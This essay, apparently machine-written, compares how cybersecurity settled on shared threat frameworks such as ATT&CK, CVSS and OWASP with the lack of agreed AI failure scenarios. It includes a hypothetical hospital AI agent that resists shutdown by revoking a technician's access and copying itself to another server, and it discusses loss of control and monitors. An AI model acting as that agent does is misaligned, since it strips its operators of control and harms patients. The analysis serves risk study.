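# Why cybersecurity agreed on threat frameworks and the field of advanced AI risk has not agreed on failure scenarios

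## The three security frameworks and the idea of an AI failure scenario

Cybersecurity specialists share three public frameworks. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues how attackers behave, CVSS scores the severity of a software flaw based on its properties, and the OWASP Top 10 lists the kinds of mistake that most often leave web applications open to attack. A bank in one country and a hospital in another can use the same label for the same attack, and a buyer can test a vendor's claim to stop it. Researchers who study advanced AI have nothing equivalent. They have described many ways AI systems might cause serious harm, but they do not agree on which matter most, so they have no agreed set of cases for testing a safety method. A common explanation is that security specialists could learn from real attackers and real incidents, on systems that changed slowly enough to map, while AI researchers have none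 of this.

### The frameworks and the lists behind them

MITRE, an American non-profit research corporation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The catalogue is a table in which each column is a *tactic*, a short-term goal such as getting into a network or staying there unnoticed, and each cell is a *technique*, one way of reaching that goal. MITRE's staff wrote the first version in September 2013 for their own use. One team played the attacker on a live part of the company's network while another tried to detect it (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). Both teams used the same list of known attacker behaviour, the attackers to plan their exercises and the defenders to measure their progress. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, the part for company networks alone had grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques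 and 479 sub-techniques, with entries for 178 groups of attackers (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Security teams use the catalogue to imitate a particular group in an exercise, to find attacks they would miss, and to compare products before they buy. MITRE bases the catalogue on real-world observations and does not present it as a complete list of the ways to attack software.

The other two frameworks draw on the CVE and CWE lists. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a serial number for one known vulnerability in particular software. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of mistake that programmers or hardware designers make repeatedly, across different products. MITRE publishes the CWE list, which had 968 entries when OWASP prepared its latest Top 10.

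CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a published rule that turns a vulnerability's properties into a severity score from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and a formula calculates the score from the answers. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams across the world. Score ranges also have names (4.0 to 6.9 is "medium", for instance), and organisations use the scores to decide which vulnerabilities to patch first. But severity is only how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it, while risk also depends on how likely that is and what is at stake. A severe flaw on a machine that holds nothing of value and has no network connection carries little risk. According to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring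 System* (2023), FIRST warned users in version 3.1, released in July 2019, against relying on the score alone to assess risk. Version 4.0 followed in 2023.

The OWASP Top 10 is a periodically revised list of ten categories of web application risk, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that works on software security. Companies use it mainly to train developers and to decide what to look for in their own code. The eighth edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), ranks broken access control first and security misconfiguration second. Broken access control lets users reach data or functions that should be closed to them. The ten categories cover 248 CWE types, with between 5 and 40 in each. OWASP bases the ranking on application test results and a survey of practitioners, and it acknowledges that ten categories without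 some overlap are "basically impossible".

### One web flaw, five labels

MOVEit Transfer is a program that organisations use to exchange files through a web application backed by a database. In 2023 the web application had a very common kind of flaw, an SQL injection vulnerability. SQL is the language programs use to send instructions to a database. When a program pastes a visitor's text straight into an instruction, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL where the program expects, say, a name, and the database will execute it.

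A criminal group called CL0P began exploiting the flaw on 27 May 2023. *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, describes the attack steps. The group first used the injection to plant a small control program on the web server, named human2.aspx so that it would pass for the genuine human.aspx next to it. Through that program, the group could list the database's contents, download files, and create an administrator account with the innocuous name "Health Check Service".

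The flaw's public entry, NVD's *CVE-2023-34362*, appeared on 2 June with a description and the affected versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw's type as CWE-89, SQL injection, and its severity as 9.8, "critical". The score is so high because, according to the ratings reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), an attacker can reach the flaw over the network, needs no account and no help from a user, and can do serious damage to the secrecy, integrity and availability of the data. (Under the older CVSS version 2, the flaw scores the maximum of 10.) MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025* lists CWE-89 under "Injection", the fifth category of the current Top 10. CISA's analysts matched the break-in to ATT&CK technique T1190, described in MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), under the tactic Initial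 Access.

| Tool | What people use it to find out | Result for the MOVEit flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Which flaw is this? | CVE-2023-34362 |
| CWE | What type of mistake caused it? | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| CVSS | How severe is it? | 9.8 out of 10 (version 3.1) |
| OWASP Top 10 | How does this family of mistakes rank among web risks? | Injection, fifth in 2025 |
| ATT&CK | What was the attacker doing with it? | T1190, to gain initial access |

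The flaw can score 9.8 while its category ranks only fifth because the score rates one flaw in one product, and the rank covers a whole family of flaws. That family runs from cross-site scripting, which OWASP describes as frequent and low-impact, to SQL injection, which it describes as rare and high-impact. Injection ranked third in the 2021 edition, which was current when CL0P attacked, and its later fall to fifth did not change the flaw's score. The labels also stay relevant for different lengths of time. A customer who installs the patch no longer has to deal with CVE-2023-34362, but T1190 had been in ATT&CK for five years before this flaw came to light, and it remains there for the next flaw in an internet-facing program.

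CISA's advisory ends by recommending that defenders pick one of the ATT&CK techniques it describes, identify the security products that should stop that technique, run it against them, study how they performed, and repeat the process. This advice matters more for the comparison with AI than any of the labels, because two companies that test their defences against the same technique can compare their results.

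### What an AI failure scenario is

An AI failure scenario describes a causal path from an AI system's behaviour or misuse to serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes mapping "causal pathways from hazard to harm", and treats estimating the likelihood and severity of each path as a separate task. A scenario has to connect a capability, such as writing malicious code, to an outcome, such as a power grid failure. In this example, it would specify who asks for the code, how it reaches the grid's control systems, and which safeguard fails on the way. Without those links, nobody can say where a safety method would have to act.

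Scenarios fall into three broad kinds. *Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause using an AI system. Security catalogues already include examples of it. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK added a campaign titled "AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure", which MITRE lists among the examples of T1190, the technique that CL0P used on MOVEit.

An *accident* is unintended harm from a system that errs or malfunctions while its operators can still stop it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) to free up storage space. The agent mistakes the only copies of patients' scans for duplicates and starts deleting them. A technician notices and shuts it down, but some scans are already gone, and doctors treat patients without them.

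*Loss of control* is a failure in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. In a loss-of-control version of the hospital example, the agent infers that the technician's shutdown command would leave the job unfinished, so it revokes his access and starts a second copy of itself on another server. It continues to delete while he looks for a way in. The first mistake may be the same as before, but the people in charge can no longer reliably stop the agent.

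The kinds can overlap, as when a criminal sets an agent loose on a victim and then cannot call it back either. They are still worth distinguishing because the danger has different sources. In misuse it comes from a person's purpose, and much of the defence consists of recognising that person or his requests, but the hospital's technician had no bad purpose to recognise.

### Why it matters which scenarios come first

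A safety method is any technique that should make an AI system less likely to cause harm. Nobody can test one against every described path to harm, so testers choose some, and their choice can determine the result.

Some filters read each request to a model and block those that ask for help with an attack. In one scenario, an outsider asks the model to find and exploit holes in a government's web servers. A good filter will usually catch this request because it reveals his intent. In another, a hospital asks its agent to free storage space, and the agent locks a technician out. The filter correctly lets this request through, because the request is harmless and the trouble begins afterwards. If one laboratory tests a filter only on the first scenario and another tests the same filter only on the second, the first will report that it works well and the second that it is close to useless, though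 both have measured correctly.

The disagreement gets worse once there is a rival method and a limited budget. Suppose the alternative is a monitor that watches what an agent does on its operator's systems and halts it when it exceeds its permissions. With invented figures, let the filter stop 90% of attempts in the misuse scenario and 10% in the loss-of-control scenario, and let the monitor stop 20% and 70%. If misuse carries a share *w* of the total weight, the overall scores are

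filter: 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.8*w*

monitor: 0.2*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) = 0.7 − 0.5*w*

The filter and the monitor are equal at *w* = 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. Someone who gives misuse 60% of the weight gets 58% for the filter and 40% for the monitor, and buys the filter. With a weight of 30%, the figures are 34% and 55%, and the buyer chooses the monitor. More precise tests of either method would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about *w*, which is a judgement about which scenario matters more. Jackson and colleagues find that work on catastrophic AI risk has few methods for making that judgement systematically. They write that this makes it hard to use such analyses to decide which safeguards should come first.

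### The argument to be tested

The explanation for this state of affairs can be set out in four steps.

1. Computer security reached consensus on shared frameworks for threats.
2. It did so because it had observed adversaries, incident data and stable attack surfaces.
3. AI failure scenarios lack these three things.
4. Therefore researchers have no consensus on AI failure scenarios.

Observed adversaries are attackers whose behavior defenders have seen and documented, as CISA did with CL0P. Incident data are records of harmful events that are numerous enough to count and compare. An attack surface is the set of points where a system can be attacked, and it is stable if those points change slowly enough that last year's list is still useful.

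Published work supports parts of the argument. Jackson and colleagues hold that frameworks such as CVSS and ATT&CK suit human-driven threats with fairly stable characteristics, but do not account for an AI system that is itself the attacker or for capabilities that grow quickly. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) proposed an ATT&CK-like catalogue for advanced AI. They said its main limitation was that it would cover only adversarial actors, which excludes the hospital's accident. They also wanted the catalogue to include both real-world evidence and attacks that research suggests are possible. Including possible attacks is hard to reconcile with the second premise if that premise requires observation.

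The argument holds only if the three conditions are necessary for agreement, or at least were its main causes, and the premises do not show this. The conditions helped one field to agree, but another might agree by a different route, for example through a powerful customer or a regulator. The second premise also groups three conditions with three frameworks, though each framework may have depended on a different condition. The third premise treats AI failure scenarios as a single class, although the breach in Mexico had a human adversary and the runaway agent in the hospital has none.

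## What the security frameworks agree on, and what they do not

The argument begins with the claim that computer security reached consensus on shared frameworks for threats. Security specialists have agreed on what to call attacks, on how to calculate a severity score and, more loosely, on which web risks to prioritize. These are different kinds of consensus, and reaching one does not guarantee the others.

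### Names, a scoring rule and a ranking

ATT&CK gives specialists common names for attack techniques, such as T1190 for the first step of the MOVEit break-in, but MITRE does not rank or weight the techniques by importance. A bank that worries most about stolen passwords and a hospital that worries most about ransomware can therefore use the same catalogue without agreeing on priorities.

CVSS gives analysts a common rule for scoring flaws, so two analysts who answer its questions the same way must get the same score. They may still answer differently, and both may think the formula scores a particular flaw badly.

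Only OWASP claims to rank its categories. Its Top 10 is the closest thing in security to the agreed order of importance that researchers on advanced AI lack, but its users do not rely heavily on that order. A company that trains its developers on all ten categories has little reason to care whether injection is third or fifth.

In the earlier example of the filter and the monitor, two laboratories disagreed about a safety method because they had tested it on different scenarios. A catalogue like ATT&CK would have let them see this at once, but it would not have given the buyer the weight *w*, the share of importance assigned to misuse.

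### Adoption, reliability and validity

People can also *adopt* a framework, meaning that they use it, even if its scores are neither reliable nor valid. A score is *reliable* if different raters reach the same result, and *valid* if it tracks what it is meant to measure. Every hospital in a country could adopt the same pain questionnaire even if two nurses seldom got the same total for the same patient and the total had little to do with the injury.

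CVSS is the best place to test these properties, because it produces a number that several teams have studied. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) call it the most widely adopted industry standard for measuring the severity of vulnerabilities in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, issued a formal recommendation on it in April 2011, and the payment-card industry's security rules require it. Its reliability and validity are harder to establish than its adoption, and judging them requires knowing how a score is produced.

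### From eight answers to a score

Most of the research concerns version 3.1, in which a scorer answers eight questions about a flaw and writes the answers as a string called a *vector*. The MOVEit flaw's vector begins AV:N/AC:L, which means an attack over the network with low complexity. The table below gives all eight answers. FIRST's specification lists a constant for each answer except the one on scope.

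| Metric | What the scorer decides | Answer for MOVEit | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away can the attacker strike? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | Does the attacker need an account first? | None | 0.85 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must some other person do something? | None | 0.85 |
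| Scope (S) | Does the damage cross a security boundary into another component? | Unchanged | selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secrecy is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | How much stops working? | High | 0.56 |

The calculation starts with the three kinds of damage, which it combines into an impact sub-score (ISS):

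ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 1 − 0.085 = 0.915

With scope unchanged, the impact is this figure times 6.42:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.873 (with the unrounded ISS)

The other four constants determine how easy the flaw is to exploit:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The two parts add up to 9.760. The specification caps the sum at 10 and then rounds it up to one decimal place, which gives 9.8, which is rated "critical".

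Now suppose that the attack works only if somebody clicks on a link. User Interaction changes from None to Required, its constant falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and everything else stays the same:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

The sum is 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8, a "high" score. Ordinary rounding would give 8.7. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formula and rounding rule, and FIRST's examples include a 2016 Google Chrome flaw with this second vector and a score of 8.8.

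A company that patches critical flaws this week and high ones next month would therefore treat the two cases differently because of one answer. By Mell and colleagues' count, the MOVEit vector was the most common in January 2021, shared by 9,979 of the 73,446 vulnerabilities that NVD had scored under version 3.1.

### Where the constants came from

The constants come indirectly from expert judgement. For example, the formula treats an attack that needs a click as 0.62/0.85, or 73%, as exploitable as one that does not, but nobody measured that ratio. Between 2014 and 2015, the CVSS Special Interest Group, the committee that maintains the system for FIRST, collected a set of real vulnerabilities and answered the eight questions for each. Its members then judged each vulnerability as a whole and labelled it low, medium-low, medium-high, high or critical. The labels covered only a small number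 of the 2,592 possible vectors.

The committee next gave each level of severity a range of scores, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for "high", and brought in the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to find a formula that would put each labelled vector into its range. The committee hoped that a formula that reproduced the experts' labels would also give sensible scores to the vectors nobody had labelled. No formula met all the requirements. FIRST explains that correcting one misplaced vector pushed others further out of place, so the committee accepted scores up to half a point outside the intended range. A flaw that the experts had labelled high could score 9.3, 0.4 above the top of its range.

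The formula works, but parts of its design are unexplained. When scope changes, it includes a term raised to the 15th power, and the specification gives no reason for it. The committee has also not published enough of its data for an outsider to repeat the fitting. A group at Carnegie Mellon University, which included Jonathan Spring, a co-author of the NIST report, objected to the arithmetic. "High" is worse than "low" by no defined amount, yet the formula multiplies and adds the ratings as if the amount were known. The group compared this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". Mell and colleagues concede that such mathematics is invalid in most cases, but argue that people mostly need to know which flaws are worse than others, and that a formula can get the order right even if its inner workings make no sense.

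### How well the formula fits its makers' opinion

Mell and colleagues tested whether CVSS gets the order of severity right by having 12 members of the committee compare vectors. They used the 66 most common vectors, which together covered 90% of the vulnerabilities NVD had scored under version 3.1. A program showed each member two vectors at a time, and the member marked them as equal in severity or marked one as greater or much greater than the other. The program then built a complete ranking from the member's answers. The researchers instructed members to rely on their own opinion and disregard existing CVSS scores. The task took three and a half hours on average.

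A voting procedure then merged the 12 rankings into one, which sorted the 66 vectors into 16 groups of equal severity. The researchers then looked for the scores closest to the official ones that fit this common ranking. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. The severity label changed for only one of the 66 vectors, which had an official score of 6.8 ("medium") but scored 7.2 ("high") under the experts' ranking.

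These errors are small, but the method favors CVSS. The experts only gave a ranking, and the researchers then chose the scores closest to CVSS that were consistent with it. So the result does not mean that an expert scoring a flaw from scratch would come within 0.13 points of the formula. The other 2,430 vectors with a score above zero remain untested.

The 12 members disagreed more than the merged result suggests. On average, two members differed on 22.5% of the pairs of flaws, and on 14.4% they held opposite views about which flaw was worse. One member, whose first attempt took only 43 minutes, volunteered to repeat the exercise, and the second ranking differed from the first on 27.9% of pairs. Voting evens out such differences, and the errors shrank as the researchers added more experts.

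Most importantly for the argument about AI, the study compares the formula with its maintainers' opinion, not with actual harm. A comparison with harm was hardly possible because, according to the summary of the draft report from NIST (2022), ground truth for CVSS measurements "has not been available", which is why the committee relies on experts. If the committee had systematically misjudged which flaws do the most damage, a formula that matched its judgements perfectly would still have had an error of zero. Researchers could also try comparing AI scenarios in pairs, since this method doesn't require a record of damage.

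### Whether users give the same answers

The formula's result depends on how a person answers the eight questions. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four security problems each. They chose common types of flaw and focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, three questions that experienced scorers had told them cause arguments.

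The Chrome flaw shows what can go wrong. An attacker hides a malformed image in a PDF, and the victim's browser runs the attacker's code when it opens the file. Does the attack come over the network, because the file does, or is it local, because the damage starts once the file is on the machine? About 70% of participants answered "network", which is FIRST's answer, and 30% "local". On Scope, around 60% answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed". If the other six answers stay as FIRST gives them, the formula produces these scores:

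| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | 8.8 (high) | 9.6 (critical) |
| **Local** | 7.8 (high) | 8.6 (high) |

Two disputed answers can thus move the score by 1.8 points. Of the three questions, participants agreed least on Scope. Their answers scored below 0.1 on Finn's coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement, for all five flaws on which the researchers tested it. One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

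User Interaction caused similar trouble in cases where an attacker plants a malicious script on a web page and the script runs in every visitor's browser. FIRST counts the visit as an interaction because the victim has to go to the page, but only 58% of participants did. Participants had six and a half years of CVSS experience on average, and years of experience made no measurable difference to how well they scored. Consulting the documentation helped, but about 30% had never read it.

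Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again. For 68% of them, the severity rating of at least one problem changed. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed, which is still a lot for the same person rating the same description. Half of the ratings concerned missing precautions that some participants did not regard as vulnerabilities at all. Excluding these makes little difference, since 25 of the remaining 59 ratings (42%) also changed.

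Wunder and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose, and their participants had only a short description of the software, which a company's analysts would often already know. The figures therefore probably overstate how often CVSS scores differ in general. But Hannes Holm and Khalid Afridi also found disagreement in an earlier study of CVSS version 2, where 38% of participants' severity ratings differed from NVD's.

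People who use CVSS know that its scores are inconsistent and use it anyway. Wunder and colleagues' summary says that 85% of participants find CVSS inconsistent and 80% find it useful, but the detailed results are milder. Almost half agreed that there is too much inconsistency, and about three quarters called CVSS useful. The 85% probably refers to a separate statement, that scores differ depending on who calculates them. Several participants valued CVSS as a way to tell customers how bad a flaw is. One admitted that he chose an answer arbitrarily because it produced the low score that seemed right to him. He fitted the eight answers to a score he had already settled on, so the formula only made his judgement look like a calculation.

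### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), released on 1 November 2023, abandons the formula. The committee sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Experts compared combinations that represented the groups, and their comparisons determined an order from least to most severe. The experts then set the boundaries between severity bands, such as "medium" and "high", and the committee spread the groups over the scores available in each band. A scorer's answers now place a flaw in a group, and the flaw receives that group's score, with a small adjustment for how much less severe it is than the worst flaw in the group.

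This removes the unexplained constants and the 15th power. As with Mell and colleagues' 12 members, the experts rank first and the numbers come afterwards. Severity in CVSS therefore still rests on expert opinion, but more openly.

The new version also drops the Scope question, and scorers instead rate the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. User Interaction now has a middle answer, "passive", for victims who only visit an infected page. Both changes address points where Wunder and colleagues found confusion, but their study covered version 3.1, so it cannot show whether scorers now agree more often.

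### Severity used as risk

Even a perfectly reliable severity score would not show an organisation what to fix first. The Carnegie Mellon group's main complaint was that companies use severity scores to decide this anyway. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at the university's CERT Coordination Center and sat on the CVSS committee, ranked the three things that determine risk in a set of slides, *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017). He put what an organisation stands to lose first, whether anyone is attacking second, and the vulnerability last. The base score, which the eight answers produce, describes only the vulnerability, and Manion calls it "nearly irrelevant" to risk.

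CVSS also has optional questions about the state of attacks and the user's own systems, and answering them can change scores considerably. When Manion's team scored vulnerabilities under version 2 using only the base questions, 47% came out as high. Once the analysts had also answered the optional questions, 8% did. His slides also include Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords. It scored 5.0, a "medium", under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3. The difference comes entirely from the scoring rules, since the flaw had not changed.

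FIRST does not dispute the distinction. Its version 3.1 specification recommends answering the optional questions to get a more accurate severity score, and it places money lost, lives threatened and the number of customers affected outside the scope of CVSS. On this reading, the base score is one input to a decision that each organisation has to make for itself. Version 4.0 also encourages users to answer the optional questions, though it cannot compel them. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that skipped questions are scored as the worst case, so an organisation that wants a lower score has to supply information about its own situation.

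Practice has not caught up. Of Wunder and colleagues' participants, 56% used CVSS in risk assessment and 59% used it to decide what to fix first, but only 55% used either of the optional scores at work. One participant said that clients insist on a CVSS score even when it does not suit the problem, so wide adoption can also spread misuse.

### Scores and actual attacks

The misuse does damage because severity scores are a poor predictor of attacks. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci used the method that doctors had used to link smoking to lung cancer. They compared vulnerabilities that criminals had exploited with similar ones that they had not. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because its CVSS score was high was equivalent to picking flaws at random. Whether an exploit was for sale on the black market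 was a much better guide.

Later figures are a little kinder to CVSS. FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that learns from records of past attacks. It estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit a given vulnerability within the next 30 days. FIRST compared the two systems on data from October 2023:

| Rule for what to fix | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited |
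|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7.0 or more | about 57% | about 82% | about 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | about 3% | about 63% | about 65% |

The CVSS rule catches 82% of the exploited flaws by fixing 57% of all flaws, which is better than the 57% that fixing the same number at random would catch. But 96 of every 100 repairs go to flaws that nobody attacked during the month. The EPSS rule misses more of the exploited flaws but needs about a twentieth of the work. This comparison comes from the organisation that publishes EPSS, and it depends on which attacks its partners' sensors recorded. It is also slightly unfair to CVSS, which was not designed to forecast attacks.

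CISA took a simpler approach in November 2021 with its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA lists a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and users can do something about it. It added the MOVEit flaw on 2 June 2023, the day the flaw's CVE entry was published. At the end of 2025 the catalogue had just under 1,500 entries, well below 1% of all published vulnerabilities. The catalogue does not predict which flaws will be exploited, because a flaw can be added only after attackers have used it against someone.

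Spring and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon replaced the numerical score with a decision tree, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An organisation that runs the software asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed its own system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and what a successful attack would do to people and to the organisation's work. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from "defer" to "immediate". In June 2023, a payroll company with MOVEit on an internet-facing server would have ended up near the urgent end, while a laboratory with a copy on a disconnected test machine could have waited. Both would have used the method correctly, because SSVC is designed to lead organisations in different situations from the same questions to different decisions, not to a common ranking.

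EPSS and CISA's catalogue need records of attacks, but the CVSS committee built its formula without them. In security, then, incident data seem to have been more useful for correcting a common score than for agreeing on one.

### What the first premise can bear

Premise 1 is true if "consensus" means adoption. Specialists across the world use the same names for attacks and the same procedure for scoring flaws, though they know the procedure has faults. If "consensus" means that they reach the same results, the premise is false, or at least unproven. Trained users rate common flaws differently, many change their own ratings when they score a flaw again, and the scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Only OWASP offers a common ranking of what matters most, and it covers only web applications.

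This lowers the standard that AI researchers have to meet. They cannot agree which failure scenario deserves the most weight, but security specialists have not reached an equivalent agreement either, and their newest methods leave that judgement to each organisation. Security specialists can, however, find out where they disagree. Because all the scorers were answering the same question about the same flaw, Wunder and colleagues could show that 40% of them differ from the rest about Scope. Two AI researchers who give different weights to loss of control may not even have the same chain of events in mind.

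## What is agreed and disputed about AI failure scenarios

Researchers on advanced AI share many names for what could go wrong. They have no common rule for scoring those risks, and their answers vary widely when asked which matter most.

### A database of names

The nearest equivalent to ATT&CK is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at MIT and their partners compiled from other people's lists. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk from 43 published frameworks, according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025). *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) gives the current count as 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

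The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the database, sorts the entries using two taxonomies. The first classifies them by cause, which covers whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and at what stage of the system's life it occurs. The second classifies them by subject, in seven domains with 24 subdomains. When the hospital's agent deletes patients' scans by mistake, the cause is an AI system acting unintentionally after its release, and the subject is a failure of the system itself.

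A catalogue of this kind lists what people worry about, but an entry can name a danger without describing how it would lead to an injury or a loss. The labels also overlap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the 24 subdomains for a large survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and had to explain how "weapons and cyberattacks" differs from "dangerous capabilities". The first covers people who use AI as a weapon, and the second covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. They concede that an AI system helping somebody to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. An analyst can check a server's logs for signs of technique T1190, but can't use logs to decide which of two overlapping risk headings is right.

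The lists behind the database also differ in what they include. In 2024, researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, and their colleagues found that even the most thorough list missed about 30% of the risks found across all the lists. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a list for chatbot makers doesn't need to cover autonomous weapons.

People do use the taxonomy. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers matched more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents to it, but the people who wrote those documents had used their own words. Rival schemes also keep appearing. Golpayegani and colleagues describe one from IBM that sorts risks by where they arise, such as in training data or a model's output, and one from the consultancy Eticas with ten main risks. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*,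 Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) write that companies face a mass of fragmented guidance, and they propose another framework to address this, with 19 attackers' objectives and 40 techniques.

### The shorter lists of governments and companies

Governments and AI companies can't manage 1,725 risks, so they choose a few. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the European Commission says developers of the most advanced models can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

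California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, applies to large developers and defines a "catastrophic risk" by both its cause and its size. The Code and the law also require incident reporting. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared several companies' policies with the Code. Three of those policies appear below in the versions the institute used.

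| Document | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyber offence | Manipulation | AI that automates AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate category | Yes, by name |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | No | No | A model that evades the control of its developer or user |
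| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No category of that name, but related abilities under study |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Yes | Under study, with no threshold | No | Yes | No separate category |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A model whose reasoning could help it undermine human control |

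Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so that row is now history.

Only biological and chemical weapons are fully covered by all five documents. Cyber offence comes close, but the documents use the term for different events. The EU Code clearly covers a criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in. SB 53 is narrower because its cyberattack clause concerns a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The law also sets a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a break-in that cost a hospital $10 million would not qualify.

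Frameworks differ most in how they treat loss of control. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists it as a separate risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists some of the abilities a system would need to escape human control, such as copying itself and undermining safeguards, as areas for further research. Two companies could therefore both claim to have covered loss of control even though they tested for quite different things.

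### What people mean by loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control strictly. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The report concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it. It separately treats the *passive* kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer steer it.

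*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for both kinds. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the stricter definition, on the grounds that emergency planners need to distinguish catastrophes from less serious incidents. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) identify concerns ranging from an AI system quickly copying itself out of its developer's computers to a gradual loss of human influence.

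Suppose the hospital's agent locks the technician out and goes on deleting until a colleague unplugs the servers that afternoon. Its operators lost control in an ordinary sense, because they could not reliably stop it, but the strict definition excludes this case because one person regained control within a few hours. Now suppose that over fifteen years the hospital hands its scheduling, purchasing and finally diagnoses to AI systems, until the staff could not run it without them, though no system ever resisted an order. The Singapore definition can include this case if the hospital has no clear way back, but it is hard to see how SB 53 could, since no model evaded anybody.

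Preventing the first event requires a monitor and an off switch. These would not help prevent the second, which would require the hospital to keep training people in work that machines already do more cheaply.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, notes that loss of control now appears in laws and company policies, although policymakers lack a shared understanding of what it "concretely denotes". Its researchers Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) therefore propose grading it by how severe it is and how long it lasts, as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. The scale would cover both the brief hospital incident and a permanent catastrophe under different names, though legislators may not adopt it.

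### No common way to score

No scoring system for AI risk has the standing that CVSS has in cybersecurity. Under the EU Code, developers must use "state of the art" methods to model risks, but the drafters did not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that specialists do not agree on what they are. An AI Vulnerability Scoring System exists, but it scores flaws in particular systems, so it would not cover the hospital's agent if nobody attacked it. Several groups are building quantitative risk models.

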